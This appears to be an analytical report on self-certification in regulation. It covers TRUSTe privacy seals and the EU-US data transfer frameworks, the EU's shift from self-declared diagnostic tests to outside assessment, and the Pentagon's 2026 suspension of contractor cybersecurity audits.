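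By October 2001 Timothy Muris chaired the FTC. He saw good arguments for a privacy law but said it was "too soon to conclude that we can fashion workable legislation" (FTC, 2001). He first wanted to learn from the recent experience with privacy notices that Congress had required from financial firms, and he promised 50% more resources for privacy work under existing law. Sheila Anthony, who had voted with the majority in 2000, disagreed. In *Statement of Commissioner Sheila Anthony on the Commissions Privacy Agenda*, Anthony (2001) wrote that the private sector as a whole "continues to fail to effectively self regulate".

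Congress had not acted on the recommendation, so Muris had no outside check to abolish. But he removed the threat of legislation that had given websites a reason to improve, and self-regulation became entrenched. The Obama administration tried to replace it with a privacy code in 2012 but failed.

### Why untrustworthy sites bought seals

The seals remained in use after the threat had passed, and an economist at Harvard Business School tested whether visitors could learn anything useful from them. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared TRUSTe's membership list from early 2006 with safety ratings of about half a million popular sites. The ratings came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software entered a new email address in each sign-up form and counted the messages that followed. The software also installed the sites' programs on virtual computers and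 scanned them for spyware.

| | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites with a TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Sites without one | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |

Most sites with the seal were fine. But a visitor who knew nothing else about a site should have trusted it slightly less after seeing the seal. Bayes' rule shows why. Let P(t) be the probability that a site is trustworthy, and P(t | seal) the probability once the visitor has seen a seal:

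P(t | seal) = P(seal | t) × P(t) / [P(seal | t) × P(t) + P(seal | not t) × P(not t)]

A privacy seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely than untrustworthy ones to have a seal. In Edelman's data, 0.17% of trustworthy sites had one, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy sites.

Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, in which an offer attracts the people its provider least wants, as when bad drivers are the keenest to buy car insurance. A site that people have reason to distrust can gain a lot from a privacy seal. A strict certifier would turn it away, but TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' descriptions of their own practices. It charged members up to $7,999 a year and earned nothing from applicants it refused. In ten years it had revoked only two certifications, and it had not required any member to make changes in response to the 3,416 complaints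 it had received since January 2003.

TRUSTe's membership also became less trustworthy over time. None of its 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later ratings, compared with 1.8% of members in January 2000 and 3.4% in January 2006. (The last figure is below 5.4% because it covers all members, including less popular sites.) Edelman had to assume that sites had not changed since they joined, so the trend is only approximate. It fits TRUSTe's history, though. TRUSTe was founded by reputable companies that preferred seals to FTC regulation, and more controversial sites joined later. Visitors who were slow to notice the change would have kept trusting the seal because of its early members' reputations.

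A rival explanation is that sites with seals tend to be complex and so have more ways to fail an automated test. When Edelman looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads, the link between the seal and untrustworthiness was weaker but still statistically significant. TRUSTe replied that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and sometimes erred towards rating sites as untrustworthy. It added that, of the four untrustworthy members Edelman had named, two had left the programme and another was on its member list by mistake. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

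Harsh ratings would make both groups look worse, so they do not explain the gap by themselves. TRUSTe's point about privacy is stronger because its rules did not restrict software downloads or email volume. A site could follow every rule and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. The study is therefore good evidence that the seal misled visitors who took it as a sign of general good conduct, but weaker evidence that members broke TRUSTe's privacy rules.

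A rival seal, BBBOnLine, examined applicants more closely and required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau with a satisfactory record on complaints. Only three of its 287 sites in the sample (about 1%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without the seal. The difference was not statistically significant, however, and the estimate for complex sites was in the opposite direction. The closer examination also took time, and BBBOnLine had a backlog of applicants and had issued only 631 certificates. It eventually closed the privacy programme, while the more lenient certifier stayed in the market.

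### The FTC's case against TRUSTe

In November 2014 the FTC accused TRUSTe of failing more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013 to carry out the annual reviews it had promised. TRUSTe had also let clients keep describing it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. It agreed to pay $200,000 and not to misrepresent its certification process again, and the FTC (2015) approved the final order the following March. TRUSTe's chief executive called the problems isolated and said the company had done its reviews in a majority of cases, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014).

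Even if the whole payment was for the missed reviews, it came to less than $200 per review, a small fraction of what a member could pay TRUSTe in a year. The case also depended on TRUSTe having told the public that it reviewed every member annually. A certifier that promised less would have been harder to pursue, and the FTC had told Congress that the same was true of websites.

### How a company joined Safe Harbor

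TRUSTe's seals also covered a second scheme, the Safe Harbor agreement between the United States and the European Union. An EU directive that took effect in October 1998 banned transfers of personal data to countries without "adequate" privacy protection. The US Department of Commerce's *Safe Harbor Overview* contrasts Europe's comprehensive laws and data protection agencies with the American mix of legislation, regulation and self-regulation, which varies by sector. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 26 July 2000* accepted individual companies that signed up to seven privacy principles, which avoided having to accept American law as a whole.

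Suppose a payroll company in Ohio wanted to process the salaries of German workers. One of its officers would sign a letter to the US Department of Commerce. The department's *How does an organization self-certify that it adheres to the Safe Harbor* required the letter to give the company's contact details, describe what the company did with personal data from the EU, and describe its privacy policy, including where the public could read the policy and when it took effect. The company could lawfully receive the data from the day it certified. It had to verify that it was keeping its promises, but the department allowed it to do so by self-assessment.

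According to the European Commission (2013), joining was voluntary, but the rules bound any company that joined. A worker in Germany who thought a member company had misused her data could complain to the company, and then to an independent dispute body it had chosen. The FTC could treat a broken promise as a deceptive practice, and had committed to prioritising cases referred by seal programmes or European governments. The Department of Commerce kept the public list of members but did not certify them.

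Under Safe Harbor, as with adult bicycle helmets, outsiders wrote the standard and each company checked its own compliance. A helmet maker has to meet the federal standard regardless of what it promises, but the FTC's power over a Safe Harbor member came from the member's public statement. Reviewers for the EU warned in 2004 that the FTC might have no authority over a member that published no privacy policy.

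### What an audit of the list found

On 17 October 2008 the consultancy Galexia downloaded the Department of Commerce's list and checked every entry. Connolly (2008), in *The US Safe Harbor*, reports that the list had 1,597 entries but only 1,109 distinct, current members that handled European data. Only 348 of these members passed Galexia's tests, which covered just one of the seven principles, on enforcement and disputes, and basic points such as whether anyone could read the privacy policy.

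Many companies had no accessible policy, or had one that didn't mention Safe Harbor. One company's entire policy was a sentence claiming that its privacy measures exceeded the requirements. Others had chosen expensive dispute bodies. The American Arbitration Association charged at least $120 an hour for a minimum of four hours, plus a $950 fee, so a complaint could cost $1,430 or more. Connolly counted choosing an expensive body as a failure, which a company might reasonably dispute. Even if all 107 companies excluded at that step had passed, the pass rate would have risen only from 31% to 41%.

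Another 206 organisations falsely claimed on their websites to be Safe Harbor members. Seal programmes had accredited 36 of them as current members, so seals gave little protection against false claims. Reviews for the EU in 2002 and 2004 had found similar faults in members' privacy policies. The Department of Commerce nevertheless claimed in 2007 that the EU regarded the scheme as a "gold standard".

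Galexia read web pages and did not inspect databases, so its audit can't show how many companies misused personal data. But a public privacy policy is among the easiest parts of the scheme to get right, and officials could have found the failures by reading the same pages.

Enforcement then increased, and the FTC brought ten Safe Harbor cases between 2009 and late 2013, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *EU gives US Safe Harbor another chance*. By then, about 10% of the companies claiming membership were still missing from the current list. The European Commission made 13 recommendations and said it would decide in summer 2014 whether to suspend, change or revoke the scheme. One, quoted by the law firm ZwillGen, was that officials should investigate a certain percentage of members without waiting for a complaint. Galexia (2013) told the European Parliament that compliance and enforcement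 had improved somewhat but that the level of false claims remained high.

### Two annulments and a third agreement

After revelations in 2013 about mass surveillance by American intelligence agencies, critics also objected that a company might keep every promise to its customers and still have to give their data to the government. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, complained about Facebook's transfers of data to the United States, and in October 2015 the Court of Justice of the European Union annulled the Safe Harbor decision. In July 2020, in another case involving Schrems, it annulled the decision behind Safe Harbor's replacement, Privacy Shield. *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, published by noyb, the organisation that Schrems chairs, attributes both rulings to American surveillance law and the lack of legal remedies in the United States.

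The judges did not reject self-certification in principle. In 2015 they said that its reliability depended on effective means of detecting and punishing violations. The two governments kept it in both later agreements and added outside checks around it:

| | Safe Harbor (2000) | Privacy Shield (2016) | Data Privacy Framework (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining | The company certifies itself | The company certifies itself, and the Department of Commerce reviews the application before listing it | As in 2016 |
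| Later checks | The company's own, or an outside programme's if it prefers | The Department also reviews some members on its own initiative and looks for false claims | As in 2016 |
| Complaints about a company | A dispute body, which may charge | A free dispute body, with binding arbitration as a last resort | As in 2016 |
| Complaints about surveillance | No special route | An ombudsperson in the State Department | A Data Protection Review Court in the Justice Department |
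| Result | Annulled in 2015 | Annulled in 2020 | Upheld in 2025, appeal pending |

Checks on companies increased mainly in 2016, when the United States accepted much of what the European Commission had requested in 2013. These checks would have caught many of the missing policies and false claims that Galexia found. They still largely cover what a company has published or told officials, and members do not need an outside inspection of how they handle data.

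The main change in the 2023 framework was the Data Protection Review Court. President Biden created it by executive order because the judges had found in 2020 that the ombudsperson was not independent enough and could not bind the intelligence agencies. noyb points out that any president can change such an order, and describes the new framework as largely a copy of the two that the judges annulled.

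### Why self-certification came back

The court's rulings are part of the reason companies continued to certify themselves. The court objected mainly to government surveillance, and an auditor visiting the payroll company in Ohio could do nothing about that. Negotiators could answer the judges by changing the surveillance rules and leaving self-certification in place.

American law also left few alternatives to self-certification. Congress had not passed a general privacy law when the two sides negotiated either replacement, so no federal agency could enforce the European principles against companies that had not promised to follow them. Self-certification solved this problem because companies made that promise when they certified. Compulsory inspections of thousands of companies would have required inspectors and probably a new statute, and the Biden administration could not get legislation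 even for the surveillance remedy the court had demanded.

An annulment also put pressure on both governments to act quickly. When Safe Harbor fell, its members lost their legal basis for receiving European data and had to find another, such as standard contract clauses approved by the European Commission. Companies on both sides of the Atlantic therefore wanted a replacement soon, and revising the old scheme was the quickest way to write one. Congress could leave the problem to negotiators, although critics had hoped that a court defeat would lead to stricter privacy law in the United States.

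### The appeal and the FTC's independence

Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the 2023 decision. The court refused on 3 September 2025 (Wery, 2025, *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*). Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice, which had annulled the first two agreements. As of 19 November 2026, that court had not ruled (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*). His challenge concerns the independence of the Data Protection Review Court and the bulk collection of data by American intelligence agencies without prior authorisation. More than 3,700 organisations now take part in the framework.

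A second dispute, over the FTC's independence, bears more directly on self-certification. In June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the US Supreme Court upheld President Trump's removal of an FTC commissioner without cause. EU treaty law requires an independent authority to oversee data protection. The European Commission's 2023 decision refers to the FTC 259 times, by noyb's count. In July the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, asked the Commission to review the framework. The Commission was still assessing the matter in November.

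Alex Greenstein, who directs the framework at the Department of Commerce, told a conference that month that the ruling had no practical effect because the FTC could still enforce companies' promises. Greenstein added that a complaint reaches the FTC only after the company, the dispute body and the arbitrators have failed to resolve it. If so, the FTC's independence matters in few individual cases, but the early stages of enforcement also depend heavily on the company and a dispute body it chooses.

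Louisa Klingvall, the European Commission official responsible, tried to reassure the same audience that the Supreme Court's ruling chiefly affects the commercial side of the framework, not government access to data. But the commercial side rests on self-certification. Schrems told Duball's publication in August that his lawyers were drafting a new complaint based partly on the FTC's loss of independence, though he had not filed it by November. If he wins on that ground, changing the surveillance rules will not be enough to save the framework, and the negotiators will have to find someone else to enforce the companies' promises.

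## Laboratory tests in Europe and the move to outside assessment

In October 1998, the European Union adopted a directive that let the makers of most diagnostic tests declare for themselves that their products met the legal requirements. A 2017 regulation gives most of that checking to outside assessors. It has applied to new tests since May 2022, but makers can keep selling many older tests on their own declaration, in some cases until the end of 2029.

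The interim regime in this case is the transition from the 1998 directive to the 2017 regulation, during which tests that no outsider has assessed may stay on sale. EU lawmakers set an end date for this transition and have since moved it twice. The EU did not design the 1998 directive as temporary. It had no end date and remained the law for more than 23 years.

### From a list of exceptions to four risk classes

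Both laws cover in vitro diagnostics, which are tests on samples from the body, such as HIV tests on blood or pregnancy tests on urine. The outside assessors, called notified bodies in EU law, are mostly private companies that national governments designate. The maker chooses one and pays its fees.

Under the directive, a test needed outside assessment by a notified body only if it was on a list of high-risk products or was meant for ordinary people to use on themselves. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) puts about 2,500 tests in the first group and 800 in the second, out of some 40,000 on the market, so makers certified about 92% of tests themselves.

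A list of this kind cannot include tests for a disease that has not yet appeared. When a new disease emerged, makers could therefore declare their own laboratory tests for it compliant until officials added it to the list, however much harm a wrong result might do. The 2017 regulation made outside assessment the default. It assigns each test to one of four classes according to its purpose and risks, and a test that fits none of the specific rules goes into class B, which requires a notified body.

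| Class | Example | Tests expected under the regulation | Notified body needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Containers for samples | About 7,000 | Only for the 340 or so that are sterile |
| B | Home pregnancy tests | 14,890 | Yes |
| C | Genetic tests | 7,860 | Yes |
| D | HIV tests on donated blood | 1,200 | Yes, with extra checks |

About 24,300 of the 31,000 tests that makers expected to sell under the regulation, or 78%, would need a notified body, compared with 8% under the directive. The Commission rounds the 78% to 80%.

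Scandals over other medical products helped bring about the change. *Medical devices would face stricter EU regulation under EP vote*, a press release from the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament, links the stricter rules to faulty breast implants and hip replacements. The EU revised its laws on medical devices and diagnostics together, so test makers may have got stricter rules than their own record would have prompted.

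### One genetic test under both laws

Suppose a small company in Portugal makes a kit that hospital laboratories use to find inherited mutations linked to breast cancer. If the kit misses a mutation, a woman may skip the screening that would have caught a tumour early.

Under the directive, the company tested the kit, collected the evidence in a technical file and signed a declaration of conformity. It could then put the CE mark on the box, which allows a product to be sold throughout the EU. A national authority could ask for the file later, but nobody outside the company had to read it before the first sale. Responsibility was divided in the same way for adult bicycle helmets in the United States.

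Under the regulation, the kit falls into class C because it is a human genetic test. The company has to apply to a notified body, which audits how it runs design and production and examines the evidence that its products work. If the notified body is satisfied, it issues a certificate for up to five years, and only then can the company use the CE mark. The notified body returns for more audits, some unannounced. According to industry figures that the European Commission cites, an assessment takes about a year on average, and makers need about six more months to produce a test and prepare it for release.

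A test for HIV in donated blood would be in class D. AgencyIQ's *Proposal for IVDR extension also impacts MDR, EUDAMED* describes two additional steps for high-risk tests. An EU reference laboratory tests the product, and an expert panel advises on the evaluation of its performance.

If the Portuguese company signed the declaration for its kit before 26 May 2022, it can keep selling the kit until the end of 2028, provided it meets the conditions of the transition. A rival that launched a similar kit a month after that date needed a certificate first. The transition therefore protects older tests from competition with newer and possibly better ones.

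### Six assessors for 24,000 tests

The regulation entered into force in May 2017 and gave makers five years to prepare. The European Commission's *Factsheet for Manufacturers of in vitro diagnostic medical devices* urged them to act early because notified bodies would get busier as the deadline approached.

Makers could not apply until governments had designated notified bodies under the new law. The directive had 22 such bodies, or 18 after the United Kingdom left the EU. By September 2021, eight months before the deadline, only six had been designated under the new law, all in Germany, France and the Netherlands. Another 11 applications were pending.

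By 2021, the number of tests that needed outside assessment had risen about sevenfold, while the number of notified bodies that could assess them had fallen by nearly three-quarters. There were about 4,050 such tests for each notified body, up from about 150 under the directive. Even if all 11 applicants had become notified bodies at once, there would have been more than 1,400 tests for each.

These ratios exaggerate the work because one certificate can cover a family of similar tests. The first 31 certificates covered roughly 1,300 tests. Still, by the Commission's count, about 95% of the tests that needed a certificate lacked one, including every class D test. A survey by MedTech Europe, the manufacturers' trade association, found about twice as many certified tests, but nearly nine in ten still lacked a certificate.

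Small companies tend to approach a notified body in their own country or a neighbouring one, but neither Portugal nor Spain had one. Travel restrictions during the COVID-19 pandemic also stopped notified bodies from visiting factories.

The Commission presented the delay as a response to the pandemic, which did slow the work, but lawmakers extended the transition again in 2024, after the travel restrictions had ended. *Medical devices*, a briefing by the law firm A&O Shearman, attributes the repeated extensions of the device and diagnostics transitions to the notified bodies' lack of capacity.

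Extensions can also make that shortage worse. A notified body has to hire and train specialists before it can earn fees, and a later deadline gives makers less reason to apply soon. The Commission was aware of this and wanted applications to keep arriving during the transition so that notified bodies would get a return on their investment.

### The extensions of 2022 and 2024

In 2020 the EU postponed its parallel regulation on medical devices by a year. The Commission concluded that a one-year delay would not work for diagnostics, because the same queue would still be there when it ended. In October 2021 it proposed separate deadlines for each class, with the earliest for the riskiest tests. Parliament and the member states' governments adopted the plan in January 2022 and a second extension in June 2024. The European Commission's *Medical Devices regulations* lists the second extension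 as Regulation 2024/1860.

The dates below apply to tests that makers had self-declared under the directive. The first set of new dates comes from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, and the second from the consultancy Emergo by UL (2024).

| Class | Original deadline | After the 2022 extension | After the 2024 extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | May 2022 | May 2025 | 31 December 2027 |
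| C | May 2022 | May 2026 | 31 December 2028 |
| B and sterile A | May 2022 | May 2027 | 31 December 2029 |

The 2024 extension applied only if, among other conditions, a maker had applied to a notified body. MedTech Europe (2023) found that 51% of the older class D tests belonged to makers with no notified body agreement, although class D had the earliest deadline. Some of these makers may have put off applying in the hope of more time, while others may have found no notified body free to take them. Requiring an application helps the second group without rewarding the first for waiting.

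### Shortages against unchecked tests

Makers warned in 2021 that nearly 9,000 tests, or 22% of those on the market, would disappear under the regulation. Many others were unlikely to get a certificate in time. A cross-party group in the European Parliament, the EU's health ministers, doctors, non-profit blood services and the notified bodies all asked the Commission to act. The notified bodies stood to gain from thousands of new customers who had no choice but to pay them, so their support for a delay is good evidence that they could not handle the demand.

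Hospital laboratories were also worried, because the regulation set requirements for the tests that many of them develop themselves, often for rare diseases. The Commission cites a study of a university hospital in Leuven, Belgium, where 47% of the different tests in use were in-house but nearly 98% of results came from CE-marked products. Losing the in-house tests would have affected few results, but some of the affected patients might have had no commercial alternative. The Commission proposed extra time for hospitals as well.

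The argument for keeping the deadlines is that patients depend on unassessed tests in the meantime. The Commission repeats an estimate that doctors use diagnostics in about 70% of clinical decisions. Errors can also be hard to notice, because a patient whose test misses an infection may go home without anyone complaining about the test. Tests for serious diseases are therefore often much riskier than the products that regulators usually let manufacturers certify themselves.

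The forecast of shortages also had weaknesses. It came from makers, who wanted more time and counted products rather than patients, although a laboratory that loses one of five similar tests can switch to another. An extension also only delays the withdrawal of a test whose maker thinks certification costs too much.

Even so, the first extension was hard to avoid. There were six notified bodies and each assessment took about a year, so enforcing the 2022 deadline would have removed most of the tests that laboratories used, including many good ones. The second extension is harder to defend, because makers had known since 2017 what the law would require. The certified share of the market had tripled since July 2021, by MedTech Europe's count, but only to about 21%. Strict enforcement in 2025 would mainly have affected class D tests. Losing one of these could interrupt blood screening, while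 keeping a faulty one could let infected blood through.

### The proposal of December 2025

On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed revising both regulations to cut costs by an estimated €3 billion or more a year. The proposal would leave the risk classes for diagnostics unchanged, so most tests would still need a notified body. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* notes that makers would get no relief from the rules that moved so many tests into higher classes.

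The outside checks would become lighter, however. Certificates now expire after five years. Taylor (2026), in *Euro Roundup*, reports that the Commission wants to replace that limit with periodic reviews by notified bodies, in proportion to risk. Trevino, an independent consultant on device regulation, lists further changes in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*. Makers would not need prior authorisation for performance studies that involve only routine blood draws, and the rules for high-risk AI in tests would move from the EU AI Act into the device laws. Trevino argues that the changes specific to diagnostics all remove an external checkpoint but leave the maker's underlying duty in place.

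Notified bodies object, and their association, Team-NB, has warned of a "cumulative and systematic reduction of preventive regulatory safeguards", including fewer audits and less sampling of products, according to RAPS's *Notified body group raises safety concerns about targeted MDR/IVDR revision*. Team-NB's members earn fees from this work, but the European consumer organisation BEUC does not, and it has similar concerns. BEUC's *Revision of the EU Medical Devices Regulations* (2026) recommends keeping the current approach to assessment, limiting a first certificate to five years, and allowing an unlimited one only after a successful reassessment. This seems a sensible compromise, since many older tests have not yet had a first assessment.

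Makers broadly support the Commission's proposal. In *MDR/IVDR simplification proposal provides a more proportionate approach to life cycle oversight* (2026), MedTech Europe calls the two regulations an important step for patient safety but complains that unpredictable procedures and paperwork are reducing the supply of devices. The European Economic and Social Committee (2026), which advises the EU on behalf of employers, workers and other groups, welcomed the simplification by 191 votes to none, with four abstentions.

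Oliver Schenk, the member of the European Parliament in charge of the proposal, published a draft report with more than 130 amendments on 1 July 2026. Parliament's health committee adopted its position on 3 December. That day TÜV-Verband, which represents German inspection companies, warned that fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients, while the industry association Pharma Deutschland welcomed the result in *MDR-Reform*. Trevino expected the full Parliament to vote around the new year. Schenk hoped to start negotiations with the member states and the Commission by early 2027, according to Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Neufassung der EU-Medizinprodukteverordnung* (2026).

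### Whether the delays weakened the end state

The two extensions postponed the deadlines but kept the four classes and the legal duty to use a notified body, which has applied to new tests since 2022. Unlike the American government, which has suspended cybersecurity audits of defence contractors, the EU has not suspended outside assessment. If the present deadlines hold, notified bodies will have replaced self-declaration for about four-fifths of tests by the end of 2029, more than 12 years after the regulation entered into force.

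The delays may still have weakened the eventual rules by giving makers more time to argue for softer ones. Trevino points out that a large share of diagnostics still rely on certificates or declarations from the old directive. The Commission therefore had to get most of its evidence of problems from makers of other medical devices. If lawmakers adopt its proposal before the deadlines arrive, many older tests will move from their makers' own declarations to the lighter checks without ever undergoing the stricter ones the EU wrote in 2017.

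## American defence contractors and the suspended cybersecurity audits

When Europe had too few assessors for its laboratory tests, lawmakers postponed the deadlines but kept the requirement for outside assessment. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, went further when it faced a similar problem. On 13 July 2026 it suspended outside cybersecurity audits of its contractors, four months before they were due to become a regular condition of contracts, and it set no new date.

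### A promise to meet 110 requirements

Military contractors hold a lot of sensitive but unclassified information, such as technical specifications for weapons. Officials call it controlled unclassified information, and foreign governments try to steal it. The Pentagon relies on about 200,000 companies, roughly three-quarters of them small businesses, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026).

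Since 2016, a clause in Pentagon contracts has required contractors that hold this information to meet 110 security requirements. The standards agency NIST wrote the requirements, which cover areas such as staff training, two-factor authentication and monitoring for risks. *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, a briefing from the Washington research institute CSIS, explains that for eight years the government largely relied on contractors to report their own compliance.

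Official reviews suggested that many contractors did not comply with the cybersecurity requirements. In 2019 the Pentagon's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, found that contractors did not consistently implement them. In 2022 it reviewed ten research contractors and found all ten in violation. Ten firms are a small sample, and a firm can break one of the 110 requirements without leaving its data badly exposed. Still, the reviews gave the Pentagon good reason to doubt that contractors were securing their networks as their contracts required.

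### Scores without a pass mark

In September 2020 the Pentagon issued an interim rule, in force from 30 November, under which contractors scored themselves against the 110 requirements and reported the result to a government database. Scores could range from −203 to 110, a span of 313 points, so each unmet requirement lowered the score by nearly three points on average.

The rule set no minimum passing score. According to *A CMMC Pause Deep‑Dive Review with Brett Cox*, a podcast from Summit 7, which sells compliance services, contractors could post any score during this period. An honest contractor could report a terrible score while a dishonest rival reported 110, and in most cases no outsider would check either. But a score is a specific statement that investigators can later show to be false, which matters if the government sues.

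### From the first plan to Phase I

The Pentagon was already working on outside checks. In 2019 it announced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which was meant to verify that contractors met the cybersecurity requirements already in their contracts. That year Congress also told the Pentagon to develop a consistent and comprehensive framework for contractors' cybersecurity.

Contractors objected to the first version's complexity and especially to the cost of independent assessments. In November 2021 the Pentagon announced a simpler version with fewer levels and more self-assessment, but kept outside audits for firms handling more sensitive information. HSToday's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II, Launches 60-Day Review* reports that implementation then stayed largely on hold until late 2024 while officials finished the regulations.

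The Pentagon completed the main rule in October 2024 and a second rule, which put CMMC into contracts, in September 2025. The rules set three levels:

| Level | Information the contractor holds | Requirements | Assessor under the rules | Assessor during the suspension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Routine contract information not meant for the public | 15 | The contractor, every year | The contractor, every year |
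| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | An outside firm every three years if the information is defence-related, otherwise the contractor | The contractor, every three years |
| 3 | Controlled information that is critical to defence | 134 | The Pentagon's own assessors, every three years | None, because contracts cannot require this level |

Phase I began on 10 November 2025 and relied mainly on self-assessment, though some Pentagon offices asked for outside audits early. A contractor at Level 2 now needs at least 88 points out of 110 for a conditional pass, and has 180 days to fix the remaining gaps. It must also affirm every year that it still complies, or its status lapses.

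Phase I was clearly an interim regime, because the regulations set a date for its successor. Phase II, with outside audits for many Level 2 contractors, was due to begin on 10 November 2026. Phase III would have added the Level 3 assessments a year later, and Phase IV would have extended CMMC to all covered contracts in November 2028.

### What an auditor would have done

An auditor would have examined a contractor's policies and technical records, interviewed employees and tested selected security measures. A contractor assessing itself might conclude that it uses two-factor authentication because its written policy requires it, whereas an auditor could ask a machinist how she logs in and watch her do it.

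Defence contractors hire private firms to audit them. The Cyber AB, a private body under contract to the Pentagon, authorises these firms, and each must first pass a government assessment of its own systems. A lead auditor needs at least five years' experience in cybersecurity, five in management and three in assessment or audit. These requirements should improve the audits, but they also limit how quickly the number of auditors can grow.

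*DoD Audit Flags Weaknesses in Cybersecurity Certification Vetting, Heightening Compliance Risks* describes an Inspector General's report that recommended better verification of assessors' credentials and continuing checks on audit firms after they are authorised.

CSIS cites a Pentagon estimate that a first Level 2 audit would cost a small company about $102,000. The audit firm would receive about $31,000 of this, and the rest would cover the company's preparation, documents and staff time.

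### The suspension

Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, wrote in the suspension memo that CMMC was "structurally incompatible" with the need to expand the supplier base rapidly (Ramish and Prince, *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks*, 2026). She also cited "severe shortages in third-party assessment capacity" (SmallGovCon, *Department of War Suspends Introduction of Phase Two of CMMC*, 2026) and argued that the costs were driving small businesses away from defence work. Washington Technology's *CMMC suspension caught industry off guard, but the reasons did not* (2026) notes that these complaints were years old.

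Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026) explains that contracting officers must remove outside-audit requirements from current solicitations and existing contracts. The suspension therefore reverses existing requirements, perhaps temporarily, as well as delaying future audits.

The 110 requirements and the Phase I self-assessments remain in force. The Department of War also promised "select government-led assessments" in its announcement, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), so some contractors will still face an outside check.

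The Pentagon suspended the audits without changing its regulations. McLaughlin and Rishikof (2026), in *Rulemaking by Memo*, argue that the suspension is legally vulnerable because an agency normally has to consult the public before changing a binding rule. They concede that the Pentagon has a good case for adjusting the timetable, since the rule provides for phases. They consider its case weaker for removing requirements from contracts that already contain them, or for forbidding officials to grant waivers that the rule lets them consider case by case.

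Even if a court agreed with them, the Pentagon could probably reach the same result after a proper consultation. Congress had asked for a framework, and the Pentagon had chosen to base it on outside audits. In Europe, the legislation itself required an outside assessor, so officials needed Parliament and the member states to postpone the requirement.

### Whether there were too few auditors

About 80,000 contractors needed Level 2 certification, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Raises Concerns Over CMMC Assessor Capacity Amid Phased Rollout*. In December 2025 there were 92 authorised audit firms, or one for about every 870 contractors, with 633 certified assessors. Another 28 firms were at earlier stages of approval.

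SBA (2026), published by the federal agency for small businesses, gives a worse ratio of more than 120,000 small firms to about 100 approved assessors. But the first figure appears to include firms that could have assessed themselves, and the second counts audit firms, each of which can employ many assessors.

McLaughlin and Rishikof deny that there was a shortage. Using the Cyber AB's monthly figures, they calculate that the audit firms could have issued about 2,939 Level 2 certificates from November 2025 to June 2026 while working at half capacity. The firms actually issued 1,666, already far more than the 500 or so companies the Pentagon had expected to certify in the first year, and monthly output had risen from 123 to 279.

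These figures show that auditors had spare capacity before audits became compulsory, but not that there would have been enough auditors afterwards. Certificates last three years, so 80,000 contractors would need about 2,200 audits a month. McLaughlin and Rishikof put half of the available capacity at just over 400 audits a month by the end of the period, which implies a full capacity of a little over 800. At 800 a month, the first round would take more than eight years.

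Not all 80,000 contractors would have needed a certificate in November 2026, because the requirement would have applied only as they bid for new contracts or extended old ones. The shortage of auditors was a reasonable forecast, and the Pentagon therefore had some time to deal with it. It could have limited the first compulsory audits to the most sensitive contracts and added others as the number of auditors grew.

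In March 2026, GAO had warned that the Pentagon had not assessed what it would do if there were too few assessors. Officials replied that the number of assessors was outside their control and that they could waive the audit requirement if necessary. GAO pointed out that frequent waivers could undermine CMMC's purpose. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendation to plan for such risks, and four months later cited the shortage as a reason to suspend the audits.

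Like the European extensions, the suspension will probably make the shortage harder to fix. If the Pentagon announces a new date, audit firms will have less reason to believe it, and some of their staff may have moved to other work.

### How much the suspension saves

The Small Business Administration estimates that compliance can cost a small firm about $593,800 if it needs an outside audit and $388,600 if it can assess itself. By these figures, a firm would bear about two-thirds of the cost even without an outside audit. The $205,200 difference is twice the Pentagon's estimate for a first audit.

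Most of the $388,600 pays for security that contractors have been required to provide for years. CSIS notes that some critics of CMMC confuse this spending with the cost of the audit. Part of the money covers recurring expenses such as software licences, and a company new to defence work has to buy everything at once. But an established contractor that still faces most of this bill has probably not been meeting the requirements in its contracts, so the high estimates are partly evidence in favour of outside audits.

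Neither SBA nor the Pentagon gave a figure for how many firms had left defence work because of CMMC. The concern that it drives firms away is plausible, since a small firm may have to pay for an audit before it wins any defence contract. Large contractors also add to the burden. CSIS found that they increasingly demand Level 2 from small subcontractors that don't currently need controlled information, because the large contractors are unsure whether they will have to share some later. The Pentagon could discourage these demands, or help small firms with loans, without giving up the audits.

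### The consultation and the task force

The Pentagon gave a task force 60 days to review CMMC and asked the industry for comments by 14 August. It received more than 1,100 responses, totalling over 10,000 pages. Davies said in September that more than half favoured the pause and some reform (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). This is unsurprising, because many respondents would otherwise have had to pay for the audits. The audit firms, which had the opposite interest, asked how the Pentagon would now prove that contractors were following the rules. Davies acknowledged that this was "something that we need to resolve".

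Davies also identified a real gap in CMMC, which ignores the computers that run factory machinery. A further criticism was that an audit checks compliance only at one point in time, while threats change constantly. That applies just as well to the self-assessments that the Pentagon kept, which Level 2 contractors carry out every three years.

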